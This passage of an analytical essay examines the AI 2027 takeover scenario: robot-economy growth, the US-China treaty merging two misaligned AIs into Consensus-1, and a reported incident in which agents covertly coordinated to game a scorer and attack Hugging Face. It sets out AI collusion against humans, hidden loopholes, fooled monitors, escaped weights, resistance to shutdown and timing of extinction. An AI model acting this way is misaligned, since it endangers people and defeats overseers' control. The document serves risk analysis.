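Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In AI 2027, commanders abandon this rule. If the agreement holds, the American and Chinese armed forces can't stop involving humans in their most important decisions without breaking a promise made by both presidents.

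But the promise is vague. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A "major" action could mean only a nuclear launch, or any attack that kills people. An officer who approved every strike that Agent-5 proposed would also satisfy Bessent's wording, despite having little influence over the strikes.

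The rivalry has also continued. The American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called the AI race and the military agreement very different matters, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Officials who share Trump's view have a strong motive to find exceptions to the agreement.

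The incident channel may be more useful than the promise. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that the channel could be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship between the two countries allows.

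In the table above, a trusted channel would lower *p*, because each side could ask about a worrying development before reacting to it. The channel would work best if people ran it and could check an alarm without help from the suspected AI. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff. In 2028, such staff would be well placed to ask their counterparts what DeepCent-2 had been recommending, but Agent-5 would have a strong incentive to offer to take over their work.

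## Special economic zones and the growth of the robot economy

The arms race gives both governments a reason to build factories quickly, and in AI 2027 they let their AIs plan them. Besides weapons, Agent-5 needs these factories to produce machines that can replace human workers. In early 2028 it still runs on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips that people make. If everyone died, most of the grid would probably fail within days, and Agent-5 would stop running. So it has to keep people alive until machines can do this work.

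### Inside the zones

In 2028 America and China each set up a network of special economic zones, free of ordinary regulation and centrally planned by an AI. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high salaries and shares in the new companies. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of building factories with designs generations ahead of existing ones.

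Skilled builders are usually scarce in a boom. But if an AI could see through a worker's glasses and point to the next wire, a former accountant could soon do at least some of an electrician's work. Workers would also understand less of what they were building, because someone who fits parts one instruction at a time doesn't need to know what the finished machine does and may be unable to tell.

Central planning has worked poorly in human economies, partly because planners don't know what is happening in each workshop and managers have reasons to mislead them. Agent-5 sees what its workers see and designs the products itself, so both problems would be much smaller.

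The zones mostly build more factories, and by the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year without trade, and that trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. Trade helps most at the start, when the zones can buy parts and strip old factories for equipment. Once the robot economy needs more than people can supply, growth would slow towards one doubling a year, unless better designs compensated.

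### Where the one-year figure comes from

Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the Second World War, when car makers converted their factories to build aircraft and tanks. They imagine a similar conversion to robots, about five times faster because a million superintelligences direct it. The first robots help to build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to supply its own raw materials and energy. They estimate the speed of this growth from things that already grow or copy themselves.

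| What grows | Time to double, or to produce its own weight |
|---|---|
| The human economy | About 20 years |
| Fast-growing national economies, such as China's | Sometimes under 10 years |
| A modern car factory | Under a year |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes weeks |
| A hypothetical engineered alga | Half a day |

The car factory figure is a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. AI 2027 estimates the plant's own weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. The plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It would therefore produce its own weight in cars in under five months.

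But a factory that produces its own weight in cars has not copied itself, because it buys its steel, glass and chips from other companies and contains machine tools that are harder to make than cars. To copy itself, the robot economy has to copy the steelworks, chip plants and mines too. The calculation shows that a factory can produce heavy, complicated goods quickly, but it gives little information about the slowest part of the supply chain.

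Plants and insects are better evidence that fast copying is physically possible, because they build complete copies of themselves from simple materials. As an extreme case, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that superintelligences might eventually design an alga that nothing can digest and that doubles twice a day, so that it would cover the ocean in two months. Starting from a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide, it would take about 82 doublings, or 41 days, which is within that estimate. However, real algae stop growing when they run out of nutrients, and an engineered one would need nutrients too.

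These examples set the limits of what might be possible, but AI 2027 assumes much less. It describes growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, over a few years, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about eight months.

### Forethought's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research organisation Forethought divide the growth of the robot economy into three stages. In the first, AIs direct human workers. In the second, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. In the third, much smaller machines, perhaps assembled atom by atom, replace the robots.

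The workers with glasses in AI 2027 belong to the first stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that good direction could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, based on how far the best workers and firms already outperform the average. They expect the combined sixfold gain to shorten doubling times by only two to four times, because new factories are hard to build quickly. One critic objected that they had assumed a normal distribution of ability. If the best workers are many times better than average, the gain could be larger.

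In the imagined second stage, robots can do any physical job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and with expert direction it might get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider that result too simple. The price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, because manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If factories had to double every year, each would have to recover its cost in one year, which would make this part of the robot's price ten times larger. Rushing construction also raises costs. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers shorten it again to about a year. Davidson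 and Hadshar put more weight on another method, which compares the value a factory adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment, and also gives a year or less. Their conclusion is more cautious: early doubling times will probably be "on the order of a few years".

They expect later doublings to be faster because manufacturers usually cut costs by a fairly steady percentage each time their total output doubles. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times as many humanoids as anyone had built. They calculate a median doubling time of a few hours by that point. The calculation extends a rule of thumb across nine orders of magnitude, and they warn that a single kind of machine that is hard to improve could slow overall growth.

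In the comments, a reader asked whether the expected growth was two to four times slower than in AI 2027. One author replied that the two views didn't seem too far apart, but did not give a number. The estimates assume AIs about as good as the best humans and no better, while Agent-5 is far better. They also assume that everything the robots make is reinvested in growth. People now reinvest only about a fifth of what they produce, and at that rate doublings would take about five times as long.

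### An estimate from industrial statistics

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates depend on a few prices. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes an estimate from data on the whole American economy, using input-output tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steelworks buy ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and machinery makers buy steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder replaces workers with robots and computers and finds that the economy could double roughly every year, using 2017 production methods and no new technology.

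In *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), the first of his technical posts on the subject, he gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year for factories working at the intensity of a national emergency. The doubling time at a steady rate *g* is

ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years,

or between ten and eleven months. Making robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive doesn't change the picture much. Even with factories running only as hard as they do now, the economy would double in just over two years.

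Extra machines are of little use today without people to run them, so most output goes to consumption and the economy grows much more slowly than a robot economy would. If robots could run the machines, it would be worth building more. When production methods can also change, *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

These rates are for an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and robot factories, so they do not confirm AI 2027's figure. The real economy has few robots, and it also makes meals, clothes and television programmes. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double once AI can do human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production would climb from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

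AI 2027's boom starts from the same ordinary economy in 2028 and has only about two and a half years before the killing. AI 2027 has to assume that superintelligence makes the boom fast enough, and Binder deliberately leaves superintelligence out. His work supports a boom of this kind, but not AI 2027's schedule. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) went further, saying that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is.

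### Mines, power and chips

Faster growth uses up the best ores sooner, but Binder's first post estimates that this would slow growth only slightly. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year and add only about eight days to the doubling time.

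The time it takes to open a mine may matter more. If a new mine takes three years, a boom that began in 2028 would get its first new mines in 2031. Until then, the zones would have to take metal from other users, reopen old mines or recycle scrap. The delay wouldn't limit growth to one doubling every three years, because builders can start many mines at once.

Energy is the most constrained sector with current technology, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post cited studies in which solar panels take between one and four years to generate the energy needed to make them. If all the energy they generated went into making new panels, and each new panel started working immediately, the number of panels would double in 0.693 times this payback period, or between about 8 months and 2.8 years. Making batteries, transformers and factories would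 also take energy, which would lengthen the doubling time. Another commenter replied that the limit applies only to current panels, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in days. That is a fair point about the long term, but someone would still have to invent and manufacture the better panels by 2029.

Using fossil fuels avoids some of this delay, but Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

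Machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of other machines, are also scarce at first. The shortage should ease because machine tools can make more machine tools, but building them early means building fewer robots.

One commenter on Binder's first post thought that advanced chip making might be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling, because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of all the equipment an economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip plants, far in advance. His reply addresses the cost of expanding chip production better than the time it takes. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a large budget doesn't immediately create another company that can make them. But the zones could use existing chips more efficiently, and Agent-5 would be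 very good at this.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but large plants usually take one or two years. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, money tied up in construction for two years could have grown almost fivefold elsewhere. Binder thinks robots working day and night could cut construction time to between three and six months.

Heat becomes a limit much later. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Davidson and Hadshar think energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or 10 to 13 doublings, before the heat made Earth uninhabitable. Other pollution would arrive sooner and might not slow the robots at all. A commenter doubted that any rainforest would be left after such a boom, because countries have rarely made polluters pay. In AI 2027, the robot economy grows too fast to avoid polluting, and people put up with it because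 of the money and because the AI has captured their governments.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. This is a good question about an ordinary economy, but a factory can keep making parts for other factories as long as whoever controls it wants growth, and Agent-5 does the planning in the zones. The two governments also want weapons, and an arms race has no natural point at which either has enough.

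### The robots of 2025

Whether a million robots a month is a large number depends on what counts as a robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates output for 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
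| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

Factories made more than four million robots a month in 2025, but that count includes machines such as vacuum cleaners, which can't do jobs like repairing a power line. Factories made only about 1,300 humanoids a month. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 for the whole of 2026. Humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing, and current growth is a poor guide to demand for more capable robots.

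Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. They think that by the end of 2030, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

If AI 2027's robots are humanoids, annual production rises 60-fold in one year, to 12 million. The fastest wartime growth in Denain and Rivière's comparison is in American synthetic rubber, whose production grew about 4.65-fold a year. The supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints, which can support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, would also have to rise. Building a new factory takes at least six months in China and often more than two years in the West, though converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

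Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Agent-5 could also choose simpler machines without delicate hands, such as arms on wheeled bases and excavators it steers directly. The world made about 670,000 humanoids, four-legged robots and robot arms in total in 2025, so making 12 million a year would be an 18-fold increase over three years. That is ambitious, but AI 2027's forecast is much easier to believe if most of its robots aren't humanoid.

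### What a million a month adds up to

Suppose the zones make a million robots a month in December 2028 and production doubles every year. Over the next 18 months they would build

12 million × (2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 32 million

more robots. Here 12 million is the starting rate per year, and dividing by ln 2 accounts for the steady rise in production. By mid-2030 the zones would be making about 2.8 million a month. If production doubled every eight months instead, the total would be about 43 million, and with a four-month doubling time it would be about 125 million.

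Thirty-two million robots would make up a very large industry, but at about one for every 260 people, they would not fill the planet. If each did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, they would replace about 190 million workers, more than the American labour force.

AI 2027 doesn't give the size of the zones. If they cover 10,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028, about the size of Lebanon, they would have to grow 5,100-fold to cover a tenth of the Earth's surface (51 million square kilometres) by mid-2030. That takes about 12 doublings, or one every six weeks. The assumed starting size is generous, because assembling 12 million humanoids a year would take only about 12 square kilometres of floor at Denain and Rivière's estimate of factory density. Even if the zones started ten times as large, they would need nine doublings, or one every two months.

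At one doubling a year, the zones would instead cover about 28,000 square kilometres, slightly less than Belgium, by mid-2030. They wouldn't cover a tenth of the Earth until about 2041.

In AI 2027, the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Robots could easily fill the zones, because governments can draw the boundaries as tightly as they like, but the ocean would be much harder to fill. Covering a tenth of the Earth's surface with something as heavy as solar panels, at about 10 kilograms per square metre, would take some 510 billion tons of material, equal to 270 years of steel production at today's rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that the machines had become more like algae by then, but that would require much faster growth than the 30-fold acceleration they describe.

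AI 2027's own growth figures don't fit the crowded planet it describes in 2030. This affects when Consensus-1 would kill people, because it acts when they get in the way of its expansion. At one doubling a year, it could expand for another decade before running short of empty land. But it might have other reasons to kill people, and with 32 million robots it may no longer need humans.

### Rules that governments already waive

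China has used special economic zones since 1980, when it gave Shenzhen lower taxes and looser rules for foreign investors. Shenzhen took decades to become one of the world's largest manufacturing centres. More recently, China let Tesla own its Shanghai factory outright, although foreign car makers had previously needed a Chinese partner. An AI planner would need far broader exemptions than these human businesses received, including from rules on worker safety and machinery.

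The American government has moved in a similar direction. In October 2024 it exempted some subsidised chip factories from environmental review. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to look for ways to exempt large data centre projects too, and to make federal land available for them. The federal government owns about 2.6 million square kilometres, so 10,000 square kilometres of zones would take up less than half a percent of it. Much of the federal land is desert or mountain, far from water, power lines and workers.

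The federal government can waive its own rules more easily than those of states and counties. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre before it had air permits, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt. Residents and environmental groups objected, but in July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The objections did not stop the data centre, but a zone with thousands of factories would give many more people a reason to object.

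Binder argues that local bans would only move the construction elsewhere, because the profits would be so large. That is probably right over a few decades, but in AI 2027 the zones go from nothing to a million robots a month within a year, so even a six-month lawsuit would matter. Authoritarian governments may have an advantage here, a possibility that Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Agent-5 is allied with China's DeepCent-2, so it doesn't need America to build faster than China. If lawsuits stalled the American zones, robots from the Chinese ones might be enough for both AIs, though Agent-5 would then depend heavily on DeepCent-2 to keep its side of the bargain.

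### When an AI could do without people

An AI is self-sufficient if machines under its control can keep its computers running and replace everything that wears out, indefinitely and without human help. An AI must be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone. It could take over before then, because an AI that controlled governments could leave people working in the power stations.

An AI can be self-sufficient after replacing only part of the human economy, because it has no use for most farms, schools or clothing factories. It needs electricity and cooling from the first hour without humans, so machines must already be running the power plants and repairing the grid. It also needs spare parts within weeks or months, so robots must be able to repair one another and make most of their own components.

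An AI could go longer without new chips. If 10% of its chips failed each year (an invented figure), it would still have 59% of them after five years. It could therefore kill people before it had a complete chip industry, as long as it had enough robots, machine tools and knowledge to rebuild one before too many chips failed, using the abandoned factories and their contents. It could also get metal from scrap for a long time before it had to open a mine.

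Having enough robots to keep the power on is probably not the main difficulty. AI 2027 puts the power used by all the world's AI in 2026 at 38 gigawatts. If each gigawatt requires 5,000 workers, including repair crews and fuel suppliers (again an invented figure), that makes 190,000 jobs, or about 32,000 robots that each do the work of six people. The zones make that many robots in a day. Even with ten times as much AI by 2030, keeping the power on would take only a small part of the robot workforce.

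It is much harder to make sure that no essential task still depends on a person. Binder argues that a few tasks that machines can't do would hardly slow growth, because people freed from other work could do them. If humans had to handle one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But an AI that killed everyone would lose those workers. An economy in which machines do 95% of the tasks can grow very fast, yet it may collapse within a year of their deaths if the other 5% includes making a bearing or purifying a chemical that every chip plant needs.

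An AI could look for gaps in the robot economy's self-sufficiency by running one zone for a year without outside supplies or workers. Officials could also notice that the zone no longer needs people, because it would have stopped buying anything from them. In AI 2027, such signs are visible by late 2029, but by then nobody in power wants to act on them. Only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, such as collecting old equipment and selling it for scrap.

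Extinction requires the robot economy to become self-sufficient, but it doesn't require the zones, because profit alone would probably get the factories built, only more slowly. The boom isn't necessary either. Denain and Rivière think it plausible that factories under human management will be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030. If production then doubled yearly, they would build another 32 million by late 2032 or mid-2033, only two or three years after AI 2027's date. An AI that spread slowly through ordinary industry could also become self-sufficient, as long as people kept automating mines, power plants and chip making.

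But a slower route would leave Agent-5 exposed for longer. With the invented odds used earlier for a coup, waiting 30 months was worthwhile only if its risk of losing its position stayed below about 0.35% a month. For a 60-month wait, the limit would fall to about 0.17%. Officials would lengthen the wait if they kept some essential work in human hands, such as running the grid or making chip equipment. They would also have to keep those skills in use, because human control of a job gives little protection if a robot could take it over immediately.

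## The treaty that merges the American and Chinese AIs

By 2029 in AI 2027, robots can do much of the work that Agent-5 once needed people for, but Agent-5 controls only the American robots. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, plans China's factories and has its own goals. It is the last AI strong enough to expose Agent-5 or fight it. The treaty signed that year ends this threat by putting the two AIs on the same side.

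### The bargain behind the peace

In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman, but it is the only character in the story that really understands what Agent-5 is doing. It is suspicious of its rival, and it recognises Agent-5's behaviour because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

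By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, and new missiles and interceptors. After a long debate, with help from the AIs, the two governments agree to end the build-up. Under the central term, which the AIs propose, both countries will retire their current AIs and adopt a single successor, Consensus-1. Its programming is meant to make it want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it and its chips together, and America ceremoniously replaces the chips that run Agent-5 while international monitors watch.

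In the story, people think they have a verified disarmament treaty, but Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a sham because the real compromise is between two misaligned AIs that didn't want to fight each other. Consensus-1, the shared AI that results, inherits the goals of both. The real US–China dialogue of 2026 covers incident warnings and testing, which is far short of a shared AI.

### Why cheating is risky

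When two enemies want to disarm, whoever disarms first is at the other's mercy. AI 2027 offers a solution in a sidebar on "coordination technology". The two sides design a new superintelligence that carries out their compromise, or that always obeys their treaty, and then let it replace both existing ones.

Designing such an AI is impossible today because nobody can reliably give an AI the goals they choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to be easy once someone solves alignment for superintelligence, since a developer who can make an AI follow a company's rulebook can also make it follow a treaty. In the race ending, Agent-4 solves a version of the alignment problem when it builds Agent-5, but humans never solve it.

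The replacement is harder, because each side has to check that the other is going through with it. But neither has to trust the other's goodwill. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its opponent's infrastructure.

How strong this deterrent is depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. Suppose that strength depends only on the number of chips, that America has *A* chips and China has *C*, and that a share *r* of America's chips already run Consensus-1. If America cheats, it keeps *A*(1 − *r*) chips and faces *Ar* + *C*. It has the larger force only if

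*r* < ½(1 − *C*/*A*).

If the two sides have equal numbers of chips, a side that cheats is outnumbered as soon as the replacement begins. Once 30% of the chips have been replaced, it has 70 chips for every 130 against it. If America has twice as many chips as China, it would have the larger force if it cheated before 25% of its chips had been replaced. In AI 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China holds 10%. At that ratio, America would keep its advantage until about 43% of its chips had been replaced, so it could still gain by cheating at 30%. The treaty would be safer for China if America replaced its chips first.

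Either side could also hide some data centres that still run its old AI. But once Consensus-1 runs most of a country's chips, the treaty requires Consensus-1 to search for hidden data centres in that country too. Cheating therefore becomes riskier as the replacement goes on.

This assumes that neither designer has hidden a loophole in Consensus-1. If Agent-5 had, the 30% would fight for Agent-5. DeepCent-2 would have to find the loophole in a design that a more capable partner helped to write, and Agent-5 has already fooled OpenBrain's monitors. AI 2027 doesn't explain how DeepCent-2 protects itself. It may have caught up with Agent-5 by 2029, or it may insist on a design simple enough to check. Whether it succeeds matters a lot to DeepCent-2 but very little to humans, because a Consensus-1 that served only Agent-5 would be just as dangerous to them.

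The human monitors can count chips and confirm that the old ones are gone, but they can't tell what goals Consensus-1 has. Their inspections therefore protect the two AIs from each other without protecting people from either. Careful inspection even puts people in more danger, because it ensures that neither country keeps an AI outside the deal.

### If one AI won, or the two stayed hostile

The story doesn't depend on the merger, because Agent-5 could try to defeat DeepCent-2 instead. If it succeeded, it would also have no rival, and the rest of the story could continue with one set of goals instead of two.

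The two AIs still have a good reason to prefer a deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fight would give humans a 10% chance to notice what was happening and shut both AIs down, and that otherwise Agent-5 would win 80% of the time. Agent-5's chance of victory is then 72%, and DeepCent-2's is 18%. If they divide the future 80 to 20 without fighting, both do better, because they share the 10% chance that humans would have had.

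Lasting hostility between the two AIs would make the scenario's ending harder to reach. As long as each AI needed human soldiers, engineers and factory workers, it couldn't kill them without weakening itself against the other. Each would also gain by exposing its rival's disloyalty to humans. But if a Chinese AI told Americans in the middle of an arms race that Agent-5 was disloyal, many would dismiss the claim as propaganda.

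Hostility between the two AIs would protect people less once both robot economies could run without humans. AIs competing for land and energy would have little reason to leave much of either to people, and a war between them could kill a large part of humanity by accident. Hostility would probably still delay extinction and make it messier, and some delays would give people a real chance to regain control.

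### Whether one AI might side with humans

People could also try to ally with one of the AIs, an idea readers argued about in the LessWrong discussion under Kokotajlo's post on Buterin's essay. Lukas Finnveden wrote there that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be willing and able to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

A commenter called GideonF thought this was far from obvious. They argued that one of three misaligned AIs might offer to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of the lightcone (everything in space that Earth's civilisation could ever reach). It would get only a third by splitting the lightcone equally with the other AIs.

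Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of winning alongside humans, and a chance *q* of winning in a coalition with the other AIs. Siding with humans is better for it if

0.8*p* > *q*/3,

which means when *p* is more than about 42% of *q*. For DeepCent-2, with the 20% share from the earlier example, *p* would only have to be more than a quarter of *q*. So humans would have the best chance of recruiting the weaker AI, because its fellow AIs have the least to offer it.

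Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither verify that it will comply nor enforce the terms, and that it would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. Ruthenis expects it to corrupt any tools they ask it for to check its promises. Even if it offered a mathematical proof of good faith, it could exploit errors in the proof-checking software or mislead people about what the proof showed.

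This is a strong argument against any bargain that requires humans to rely on the AI long after the fighting ends. It also means the AI could expect to keep 100% instead of 80%, which gives it even more reason to abandon the other AIs and leaves humans no better off in the end.

However, it is weaker against a small, immediate exchange. In early 2028, DeepCent-2 could tell people where to find Agent-5's hidden loopholes. Human engineers could check this while they could still switch Agent-5 off, so they would not have to trust DeepCent-2's promises about the distant future. But DeepCent-2 would be drawing attention to a kind of deception that it also practises, and it might not expect to survive the investigation.

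The AI would also have to trust the humans. Finnveden agreed that his claim was no "slam dunk", but he thought humanity was unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources, so he would not put such a deal in a scenario meant to show one of the most likely futures. A democratic government would find it especially hard to convince an AI that later governments would hand over 80% of the universe.

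### Competitors a month behind

Humans would be in a much better position if one of the powerful AIs were really on their side. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo accepted that an aligned rival could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully. But he feared a six-month lag would be too long, and he expected American companies to merge or fall behind before then. He would be more hopeful if several of them stayed within three months of the leader during the intelligence explosion. Even then, he thought the extra work of aligning an AI would put a careful company more than three months behind.

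Tom Davidson answered that physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month lag seemed fine. He took this as a reason to oppose merging all AI development into one project. Abram Demski doubted that having more companies would help by itself, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data, and the AIs might all have the same faults.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American competitors each only one month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to the narrow leads of real companies. In this version, Agent-4 also resists when people try to shut it down, alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027, and the American government is somewhat more competent.

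| | Race ending of AI 2027 | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain keeps using it | The President shuts it down, but copies escape |
| AIs that make the deal | Two misaligned AIs | Two misaligned AIs and one aligned AI |
| What officials know | Nothing about the real bargain | American leaders know; other governments don't |
| Purpose of Consensus-1 | Serve the goals of both AIs | Enforce an arms treaty and a division of space |
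| Outcome for people | Extinction | Survival, with a quarter of space |

Competition makes the companies release powerful AIs earlier, and one of these AIs causes four deaths in a hospital by removing a safety check. The public and Congress are therefore more willing to act when the evidence against Agent-4 leaks. The President has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI, test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned.

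By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with DeepCent's AI. The two run as a single organisation in which neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by cheating. Agent-4 later spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Some put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles.

Even so, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover. They offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them take three quarters of space. That share is larger than their strength justifies, but Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller, certain share to a gamble on a larger one. An AI that cares about people will stand up for them, but other AIs can also blackmail it by threatening to harm them.

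The parties need a new way to prevent cheating, because Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to defeat the others. They build Consensus-1 and submit to it, much as citizens submit to a government that stops their neighbours from robbing them. Making enough special chips takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut high-speed cables so that the remaining chips can't train new models. AI 2027 leaves out this stage, although its robot factories of 2029 could presumably make the chips faster.

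Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks America might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. The main author says the deal could plausibly have collapsed too, and that he chose the branch where it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

A second scenario also ends with Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence for the first because the main author took the idea from AI 2027. He tried an ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He isn't sure whether this reflects the world or his own lack of imagination. The more useful result is that people survive in this scenario because the strongest country backs an aligned AI. Having more companies makes it more likely that one will build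 such an AI, but the main author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.)

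Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their scores but would teach the group something, sometimes after "recruiter" agents pressured them.

The agents also developed rules that let them claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures. Wijk and colleagues also found a few trades, such as an offer to look after another agent's files in return for the same favour.

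The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another seems to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

All of this is far from a treaty. The agents wanted the same thing, and the main participant was many copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have different goals, and either could gain the whole future by cheating the other. Signatures show who made a promise but don't enforce it. Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce the treaty, and the agents built nothing like it.

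But the incident makes it harder to argue that AIs would cooperate to break rules only if someone told them to. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few agents objected. Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that vetoed a plan to manipulate people. A conspiracy with many members could fail because some of them object, although Agent-5's single goal should make its copies much less likely to dissent.

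Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, feels that this incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved one agent, to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. "Halfway" is hard to interpret because no AI takeover has happened, and these agents made little effort to hide from humans. Her narrower prediction about hidden operations is easier to test, provided the company can detect them.

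The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. According to a passage a LessWrong commenter quoted, one AI analyst described an agent's disguised attack without making clear that it was malicious, and a second AI then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The researchers found no specific evidence that either AI had done this on purpose.

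The monitors in AI 2027 would depend on AI in the same way to check Consensus-1. They would have far more to check, and the only AIs capable of helping would be the ones that made the deal.

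## Why the scenario uses a bioweapon, and whether one could kill everyone

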